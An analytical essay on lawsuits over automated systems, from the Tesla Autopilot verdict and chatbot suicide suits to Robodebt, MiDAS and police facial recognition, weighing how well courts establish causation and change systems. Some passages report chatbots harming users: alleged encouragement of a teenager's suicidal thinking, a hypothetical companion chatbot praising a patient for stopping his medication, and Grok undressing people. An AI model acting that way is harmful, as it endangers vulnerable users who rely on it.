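The car's log was the claimants' best evidence on monitoring. When a driver ignored several warnings, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, on average within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

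### Would he have looked down anyway?

Specific causation depended on what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot. The claimants' experts could not be sure. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, who studies the safety of autonomous systems, agreed that it would be speculative to say whether he would have been using his phone.

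Moore answered that Tesla should have locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. He said McGee would then either have had no Autopilot that evening or have paid more attention to avoid losing it. He based the second possibility on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an "empirical study". Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but let him give the opinion based on his experience and the log. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a week-long lockout.

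She excluded two other opinions of Moore's, that Tesla trained its customers too little and that using unfinished "beta" software was risky, because he had not explained how either made the crash more likely. Cummings had no study either, but the judge let her testify about training because she relied on McGee's own account and on admissions by Tesla's experts. Cummings could also cite a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

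Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of that year would have avoided the crash. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph. She admitted his night-time tests, in which they approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph, even though Harrington had switched off the cars' driver assistance. The parties disputed whether Autopilot's braking still worked while McGee pressed the accelerator, so she let the jury decide how good the comparison was.

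Bloom stated the burden under Rule 702 correctly, but she treated several gaps in Moore's reasoning as matters of weight, a habit the rule-makers had tried to curb in 2023. A stricter judge might have excluded the conversations, but the log would probably still have been enough to send the case to a jury.

### The data that Tesla could not find

The claimants suing Tesla over a fatal crash nearly went to trial without the car's record of what its cameras had detected. The car had sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla told the claimants for years that it did not have the data, and one of its software managers testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted Tesla's copy. In 2024 the claimants recovered the car's computer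 from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes, and Tesla then found that it also had the data.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the claimants had spent on recovering it. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the data from a crash today.

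Both sides then used the video made from this data. It shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the claimants argued that the car detected the danger and did nothing.

At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it travels 170 feet in less than two seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 160 feet. A car that braked the moment it detected the Tahoe might just have stopped, but a warning chime would have done little to help McGee, who was reaching for the floor. The signs were visible for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. The video therefore supports Tesla's argument that McGee was careless, and it makes the missing chime the weakest part of the claimants' case. Their arguments about the road and the lockouts do not depend on the last two seconds,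 because either measure would have taken effect long before the junction.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than a day to find McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla showed that the crash would not have happened without McGee's distraction. Tesla still lost because the jury could accept this and also find a second cause.

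Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that the claimants could not name a 2019 car that would have prevented the crash, and that the law does not require a foolproof product. This argument is strong on automatic braking but weaker on limiting where Autopilot could operate, because there was evidence that General Motors already confined its own system to suitable highways. The groups reply that such limits were not yet customary in the industry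 and that consumers would not have expected them.

Punitive damages may be easier to attack. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the $200 million award would fall to about $128 million. The award is already only about 1.6 times the full $129 million in losses.

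Few other cases against Tesla will answer these questions. Tesla won one in 2023 after arguing that there was no evidence the driver had turned Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023). It has settled several since the Florida verdict. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, avoiding a jury trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The terms of that settlement are secret.

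### Can an app cause depression?

Hundreds of young people and their parents have sued the companies behind Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in California's state courts, saying that the apps addicted the young people and damaged their mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles manages those cases, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers manages a parallel group in federal court in northern California. An app's logs don't show whether it caused a user's depression, so the claimants needed experts on general causation, meaning whether the apps can cause such harm at all. Excluding those experts could have ended hundreds of claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*.

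In September 2025, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts testify in the social media addiction cases (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). Her ruling, *Social Media Cases* (2025), compared two earlier California decisions.

- In *Garner* (2024), an expert linked a railway worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust, although no study had said that exhaust causes lymphoma. The appeal judges let the expert testify. They reasoned that studies only ever show associations, that moving from there to a cause is a matter of informed judgment, and that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose because the research is unfinished.
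- In *Onglyza* (2023), an expert linked a diabetes drug to heart failure on the strength of one trial. The people who ran the trial had warned that the result might be a false positive, the expert agreed that it might be chance, and he had ignored other studies of patients that found no link. The appeal judges upheld his exclusion.

The companies also objected under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They argued that the experts had not separated the effects of harmful posts from the effects of the apps' design. Kuhl replied that a jury may blame a company for a feature it designed, but not for allowing a post. Claims Journal's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reported that in November she gave the example of "infinite scroll", a feed with no end.

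Separating a feed's design from its posts works legally, but it is harder to do scientifically. A study that compares heavy and light users measures both together. Isolating the effect of the design would take an experiment that changed the design and kept the posts the same, and the companies are in the best position to run one.

General causation also gets one claimant only part of the way. If exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*, a simple estimate of the chance that it caused a given exposed person's illness is

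(*R* − 1) / *R*

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of light users and 15% of heavy users become depressed, and that the apps cause the whole difference. Then *R* is 1.5, and the chance that the apps caused a particular heavy user's depression is one in three. Of every 15 depressed heavy users, five are depressed because of the apps, but nobody can tell which five. On this evidence alone, all 15 would lose their claims. If 25% of heavy users became depressed, all the depressed heavy users would win, including those who would have become depressed anyway.

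In *Garner*, the judges let an expert say that diesel "more likely than not" caused a man's lymphoma, though his own figures pointed to a much lower chance. He calculated at most 3,875 extra cancers for every million people with that exposure. Around 2% of Americans, or 20,000 in a million, get this type of lymphoma at some point. Even if all the extra cancers were lymphomas of this type, the chance that diesel caused the man's would be about one in six. The formula can understate the true chance, since an exposure may also bring forward an illness that was coming anyway.

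Claimants therefore have to fill in the rest with evidence from their own lives, such as when their symptoms began, how they changed with use, and what else was happening. Kuhl has had to decide who may testify about this. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the companies insisted that only an expert could identify the medical cause of an injury, and Kuhl asked where the line lay between distress that sends someone to a doctor and distress that doesn't (Bloomberg Government, *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, 2025). In April 2026 she let the companies introduce evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault (Daily Journal, *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*, 2026). Such evidence is painful for claimants, but a jury can't judge what an app did to someone without knowing what else had happened to them.

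Snap and TikTok settled before the first Los Angeles trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman known in court as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta had blamed her illness on troubles at home. Juries do not give reasons, and in a Californian civil case only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. The verdict therefore shows only that at least nine jurors, after hearing both sides' experts, thought the apps had contributed substantially to her illness, and it does not settle the scientific question for later claimants.

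In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. A state seeking such penalties does not have to prove that the app made a particular child ill, which is the hardest thing to prove.

The defence has done worse on expert evidence in the federal cases, where Gonzalez Rogers excluded key opinions from the companies' experts that March, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). She planned an August trial of state governments' claims against Meta, with an advisory jury of eight whose verdict would not bind her, as Law360's *In re* reported.

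### Chatbots and suicide

There is usually better evidence of what a chatbot told a user than of what a social media feed showed them, because the chatbot company usually has the whole conversation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of them. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

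In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No court had decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to any death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and seven more suits over ChatGPT followed in November. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These cases were still awaiting trial in early 2026, so they had produced no technical findings.

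For plaintiffs who claim that a chatbot caused a suicide, the hardest step is specific causation, which means proving that it caused this particular death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death, although there are exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The logs record what the chatbot wrote and when, but neither they nor the model's weights can show what the person would have done without it. An expert could replay the conversation many times on the same version and measure how often the chatbot answers as it did, which would help to prove a defect. Proof that the chatbot caused the death would depend on psychiatrists. Evidence of general causation, meaning that chatbots can cause suicide at all, is also thin, since few researchers have yet studied the subject.

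### The European presumption

The European Union has addressed the problem by changing the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and an update that substantially changes a product can count as a new product.

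Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Only certain kinds of damage count, including death, injury, harm to property and medically recognised harm to mental health. These rules do not compensate a person for being refused a loan or losing a job.

Several rules make proof easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show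 that the defect, the causal link or both are "likely".

In a hypothetical case, a German man with bipolar disorder talks to a companion chatbot every night, stops taking his medication and spends two months in hospital.

1. He shows the court his messages, some of which praise him for giving up his pills. That makes the claim plausible, and the judge orders the company to produce its test results and the full log.
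2. If the company refuses, the judge presumes a defect.
3. Suppose that it complies, and its own tests show the model endorsing such decisions in 3% of similar conversations. Nobody can explain from the weights why it did so with him, or prove that he would otherwise have kept taking the pills.
4. The judge accepts that full proof is excessively difficult. His psychiatrist says that he had taken the medication reliably for six years, and the log shows that he stopped two days after the chatbot's praise. The judge finds a defect and a causal link likely, and presumes both.
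5. The company can still rebut this, for instance with pharmacy records showing that he had stopped collecting the pills a month before he first used the app.

Suppose the judge is 70% sure after step 4. German civil courts normally require the judge to be convinced, so without the presumption the man would probably lose. In a country where the ordinary standard is "more likely than not", 70% would be enough without the presumption, so it may change little. National courts will have to work out what "likely" means.

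The presumption would do little for a claimant with weak evidence, but it removes the advantage a company gets from withholding records. In a European version of the Tesla case, the claimants could have asked the judge to presume a defect if Tesla had disobeyed an order to hand over the snapshot. They could not have won $200 million in punitive damages, because the Directive provides only for compensation.

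### Can lawsuits keep AI safe?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that damages claims could do much to reduce that risk if judges changed some rules. Developers know more about their systems than any regulator. If they expect to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find and fix dangers that no rule covers. Weil would hold developers liable for some dangerous systems without proof of carelessness. Courts would then not have to decide what a careful laboratory would have done, a question judges are poorly equipped to answer.

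The obvious objection is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe. Weil proposes to charge for it in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something worse:

punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could collect / chance of a case in which somebody can

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that the company and its insurers could pay $100 billion. The expected harm they could not pay for is $900 billion / 10,000, or $90 million. If the same fault has a one in ten chance of causing a $10 million accident first, the court that hears the claim for that accident should add $90 million / 0.1, or $900 million, to the damages.

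As with Posner's formula for interim orders, the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the sum is $90 million, and if it is one in 1,000, the sum is $9 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and $900 million is 90 times the compensation. The Florida award, at less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, is already being challenged. There may also be no small accident to warn of some dangers.

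The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the risk, and badly when they can't pay for the harm or can expect to escape a suit. Both sets of conditions apply to AI developers.

Developers can easily avoid being sued when nobody can trace the harm to their system. A hospital that loses its records to a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the code used in the attack, and if the model's weights were free to download, there may be no log of its use. When the victim can identify the model, the developer will blame the attacker. A person who slowly becomes more anxious may never think of suing. The European presumption does not help people who don't know whose product harmed them.

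Another objection is timing, since the Florida jury gave its verdict more than six years after the crash. By then Tesla had already recalled cars with Autopilot in response to an investigation by the federal road safety regulator, and had introduced a lockout like the one Moore proposed. The lawsuits may have added pressure. The regulator later noted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation, so its intervention was not a complete success either.

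Business groups call liability of this size an "innovation tax" and say that Tesla is paying because it added a helpful feature that most cars lacked. They are right that nobody would have sued over a car with no Autopilot. But if the feature makes some drivers stop watching the road, as the regulator found, its maker has created a risk that a plainer car does not have. The jury heard evidence of that risk but much less about how many crashes Autopilot prevents, and a verdict in one person's case is a poor way to weigh the risk against the benefit.

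*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats liability as a complement to regulation, and the Tesla case gives that view some support. The claimants' experts, Moore and Cummings, relied heavily on reports by government crash investigators, who had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for. Without those reports, the experts would have had only the log, the manual and their own experience. No comparable body of investigations exists yet for chatbots.

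## What happened to the systems after the rulings

A court ruling can end a system, make the deployer rewrite its rules or change nothing. The table shows the outcomes of six cases in which someone asked a judge to stop or restrict a system.

| Case | From claim to ruling | The system afterwards | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 22 months, to August 2020 | Paused, then back in use in 2022 | The same kind of cameras, with stricter rules and a test for bias |
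| Thompson and Carlo | 23 months, to April 2026 | Kept and expanded | A tighter policy, adopted four months into the case |
| SyRI | 22 months, to February 2020 | Stopped | A broader law on sharing data, passed in 2024 |
| Houston teachers | 36 months, to May 2017 | No longer a ground for dismissal | Other ways of evaluating teachers |
| Baltimore planes | 14 months, to June 2021 | Already stopped | Nothing in the air |
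| Offlimits v xAI | 30 days from the summons, 50 from the first demand | Ordered to stop undressing people | An EU ban on such tools, from December 2026 |

Except in Amsterdam, the claimants waited between 14 months and three years. The rulings also only partly caused the changes. Baltimore's planes stopped flying when the six-month pilot ended, and the city cancelled the contract after an election, months before the full appeals court ruled. Houston's school board failed to agree on renewing the contract for the scores in 2016, a year before the judge ruled. The teachers gained a settlement from the lawsuit in October 2017, in which the district promised not to dismiss any teacher over a score that teacher could not check.

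The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI ruling and stopped using the system. Four years later parliament passed a law that lets public bodies, and in some cases private companies, pool personal data to look for crime and fraud. Opponents call it "Super SyRI". The judges had objected that the original law hid how the state assessed people, so a government could go on combining records under a better law.

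### Grok after the Dutch order

It is hard to tell how much the Amsterdam order changed. In September 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported (*Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*) that X had reined in Grok but still had not rid the platform of child abuse material posted by users. X had also tightened its filters before the order, and regulators in several countries were investigating, so the improvement could have several causes. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, so she evidently did not think the Dutch order had solved the problem.

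In her December article on the scandal, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle mentions neither a penalty payment nor an appeal, but this is only weak evidence that neither occurred.

The European Commission had opened its own investigation of X on 26 January, before Offlimits wrote its first letter, and had not finished it by December. Comparing its speed with the court's is somewhat unfair, because the judge only had to decide whether Grok could probably still make the images. The Commission must decide whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A finding that X should have included Grok would affect far more than one feature, but users were exposed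 to whatever risk remained while the Commission worked.

### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Offlimits sued within weeks of the first reports. But people who depend on public benefits usually find out about a faulty system when their money or care stops, and then have to find a lawyer.

About 8,000 elderly and disabled people in Arkansas received help at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016 a nurse decided how many hours of care each person needed. The state then had nurses enter answers to a long questionnaire, and software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

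Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. In November 2016 a federal judge found that the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts. In January 2017 a group of recipients sued in state court, where the evidence showed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and that a coding mistake affected people with cerebral palsy. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the coding mistake had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

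In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen struck down the rule that had introduced the software because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, not because of either mistake. He also blocked an emergency rule meant to keep the software in use. In January 2019 the state brought in a different assessment, with standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing. The claimants had stopped a faulty algorithm after more than two years, but the ruling did not require the state to prove that the next method was accurate.

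A case in Idaho examined the mathematics more closely and took longer. In 2011 a formula built by the state cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012 on behalf of a group that became a class of about 4,000. The state turned out to have discarded about two-thirds of its records before building the formula, because of missing or implausible entries.

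In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it to set budgets breached the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Unlike the judge in Arkansas, he considered the formula's accuracy. The state settled and promised to involve the claimants in building a new method. A court approved the agreement in 2017, and the state was still working on the new method in the early 2020s.

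An interim order helped most of the class more than the final ruling did, because it restored their budgets while the case continued. They therefore did not have reduced care for the whole lawsuit, which lasted more than four years. The claimants could show irreparable harm, as the order required, because money paid later cannot replace the help a disabled person has missed.

### 93% wrong in Michigan

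In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that cost about $47 million and could issue fraud accusations without any employee looking at the file.

1. The software compared what claimants had said about their earnings with what employers had reported.
2. Employers reported earnings by the quarter. The software often divided the total evenly over the weeks, so somebody who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have been earning throughout.
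3. When the figures disagreed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply.
4. If no reply came, it found fraud. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Someone whom the system accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could therefore owe $15,000 before interest.

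The state reviewed a first batch of 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. A wider review covered findings between October 2013 and August 2015:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Like the campaigners' figures for false face matches, these percentages are shares of accusations, so they do not show what proportion of all claimants the system wrongly accused. They do show how likely an accusation was to be wrong, which is what matters to a person facing one. Involving an employee can provide little protection. Staff cut the error rate by about half, but a fraud finding they had handled was still almost as likely to be wrong as right.

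Unions and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making the findings automatically that autumn, without waiting for a ruling. This suggests that litigation and press attention can work quickly when a deployer has no good answer to the criticism.

Compensation took seven more years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in September 2015, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the claimants had given notice in time and in 2022, by four votes to three, that they could sue the state for damages for this kind of constitutional violation. Neither ruling was about the software. The state then settled for $20 million, for some 3,000 people. Most of the roughly 44,000 wrong findings led to no payment under the settlement. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but refunds could not undo bankruptcies or the loss of homes.

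### Robodebt

Australia's government made the same averaging mistake with ten times as many people. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, asks recipients to report their earnings every fortnight. In a trial from 2015, and at full scale from 2016, it divided people's annual income in tax office records by 26 and compared the result with their reports.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system concludes that she received A$450 too much each time:

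13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

She owed nothing, but the government treated the average as proof of a debt unless she could produce payslips that might be several years old. This moved the burden of proof onto her, even though she had fewer records than the government.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against Centrelink in several cases for the same reason. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people who received demands did not know about his rulings.

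When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, Centrelink recalculated it and told her she owed nothing, so there was no longer a reason for a ruling. Deanna Amato sued that June. Centrelink withdrew her debt too, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her lawyers kept the case going. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on income averages alone, and the following week, on 27 November, it accepted in court that it had no proper basis for Amato's debt.

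The government's concession ended a practice that had lasted about four years, but Amato's case had taken less than six months. Most of the delay was the wait for someone to bring a claim that the government could not make moot.

The class action that followed, *Prygodicz v. Commonwealth*, revealed that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to add A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the affair a "shameful chapter".

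A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found evidence of what officials and ministers had known, which the claimants did not have when they settled. The claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The inquiry led to about four times as much compensation as the original lawsuit, but Australia probably would not have held it if Masterton and Amato had not sued.

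The income averages used in Michigan and Australia were easy to test. A clerk with one person's payslips could have found the mistake in an afternoon. Courts were slow to deal with even these systems because deployers avoided rulings, procedural arguments took time, and each person lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer (about A$4,000 on average in Australia), rather than because of the technical evidence.

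### More cameras after two rulings

British police have used live facial recognition far more since Edward Bridges won his case than before. South Wales Police may have scanned 500,000 faces in the two years before the case. London's force scanned 4.2 million in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

The police figure is lower than 4.2 million faces a year. In Pinsent Masons' *Facial recognition ruling opens door to wider police deployment*, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that more than three million faces passed the cameras "last year", with 12 false alerts. The two figures are probably consistent, because Rowley's may cover only part of the year. The High Court also recorded 12 false alerts, for the period from 1 January to 10 October 2025. At a steady rate, 4.2 million faces a year would come to about 3.3 million by 10 October.

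Other figures are consistent with this. In February 2026 ten police forces owned the technology, according to Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that by July around 18 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in some form. The first figure counts ownership and the second counts use, so they do not show that eight forces adopted it in five months.

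London's police also moved from vans to fixed cameras. The force was due to put permanent ones on Oxford Street in December, according to the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest (*Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). The campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported on 27 November that the force had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use a mobile device to identify people.

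The lawsuits may have forced the police to accept safeguards. After Bridges, South Wales Police stopped using the cameras until 2022, the College of Policing wrote national guidance, and the National Physical Laboratory measured error rates by sex and race. Shaun Thompson's claim then helped tighten London's policy. In 2026 the government promised a law on the technology and a new regulator. Liberty, the group that backed Bridges, welcomed this as something it had long demanded.

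On the other reading, the lawsuits made the technology respectable. The judges in Bridges held that the police needed no new Act of Parliament, only clearer policies and proper checks, and the London force then wrote a policy to match. After winning in 2026, Rowley said, "The question is no longer whether we should use live facial recognition", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. William Page, the law lecturer who had criticised the narrowness of the claim, writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the ruling strengthened the arguments for wider use. In July a House of Lords committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she had let the cameras spread before the promised law existed. She replied that they already had a legal basis, according to Biometric Update.

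Ministers decided on the expansion before the 2026 ruling, which weakens the claim that the ruling caused it. In January, three months before the judges ruled, Mahmood had announced plans for five times as many camera vans, and the fixed cameras in Croydon were already running. A defeat in court might have stopped these plans, so the ruling did remove an obstacle.

Each reading describes a different part of the result. Litigation improved the things police could fix without using the cameras less, such as written criteria, testing and the rules for watchlists. It did not limit the number of people scanned. The claim that the scale itself was disproportionate failed in Bridges, and Thompson and Carlo did not raise it.

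In 2026 the High Court also declined to consider permanent cameras, treating the issue as speculative, although Croydon's were already installed. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (James Ball, 2026) describes the result as a catch-22, in which judges leave the wider questions to Parliament and Parliament does not take them up. The promised law could still end this impasse, but by July Mahmood had not settled what it would contain.

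### Why the court record misleads

We can't predict how often a challenge to a risky system will succeed by counting past wins and losses, because the cases that reach judgment are an unrepresentative sample.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). A claimant will accept any offer that beats what she expects from a trial after costs, and a defendant will offer anything up to what he expects a trial to cost him. They go to trial only if her lowest demand exceeds his highest offer, which happens when

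*P*c − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where

- *P*c is the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning;
- *P*d is the defendant's estimate of that same chance;
- *C* is what a trial costs the two sides together;
- *S* is what settling costs them;
- *J* is the sum at stake.

Suppose that *J* is $10 million, *C* is $2 million and *S* is $400,000. The right-hand side is then 0.16. If the deployer's own logs show that its software caused the injury, the claimant may put her chances of winning at 95% and the deployer may put them at 90%. The gap is 0.05, so they will settle. If their estimates are 60% and 35%, the gap is 0.25 and they will go to trial. Judges therefore see mostly the doubtful cases, while the clearest ones, including those with the worst evidence against the deployer, are settled privately.

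Priest and Klein concluded that when both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances well, claimants should win about half of the trials, whatever share of all disputes they deserve to win. If that is right, claimants could win half of their trials whether the technology almost always harms people or almost never does. The prediction has a mixed record. Theodore Eisenberg found in 1990 that American claimants' win rates differed from one half in many kinds of case, and Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that almost any win rate is possible if one side knows more than the other.

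Disputes over new technology usually meet neither of Priest and Klein's conditions. The deployer knows more about the system, and it often has more to lose, because a ruling for one claimant encourages thousands of others to sue. It can therefore gain by settling the cases it expects to lose and fighting the rest. Centrelink did something close to this when it cancelled Masterton's debt, and the settlements by Tesla and Character.AI may be further examples. If deployers settle this way, the cases that reach judgment will make their systems look better than they are.

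The model fits claims like Bridges's less well, because he wanted a ruling on the law, which money could not have replaced. A campaign group may also pick a case for its good facts and refuse to settle. Such groups brought many of the best-known challenges, which makes these cases unusual in the opposite direction.

Many disputes never become cases. A defendant may not know that police found him with a face search, and a benefit claimant may pay a debt they don't owe because contesting it would cost more. The cases that are brought also get uneven coverage. Lawyers, journalists and academics return to Houston, SyRI and Bridges because a judge faulting an algorithm makes a good story and a useful precedent, but they seldom write about suits that failed for lack of an expert. The well-known failed challenges, such as Eric Loomis's, tend to be the ones that reached a high court.

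### Counting the cases

George Washington University's AI Litigation Database lists American cases from the complaint onwards, whether or not a judge publishes an opinion, so it includes suits that settle. The cases involve systems ranging from hiring software to self-driving cars. But its editors can list only the cases they learn of, and nobody can tell from a private settlement who would have won, so the share of entries recorded as wins is not a success rate.

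*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues, mostly at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, begins instead with the systems. It draws on documents, news reports and interviews to identify 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Legal action was one of several reasons for stopping them, and often accompanied press criticism, protest or the agency's own discovery that the system did not work well.

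This avoids treating the courts as the only thing that stops bad systems, but it leaves out every system that survived. Measuring how often litigation works would require listing systems when they launch, for example from a complete government register of algorithms, and following all of them for several years, including those that nobody sued over. Nobody seems to have published such a study.
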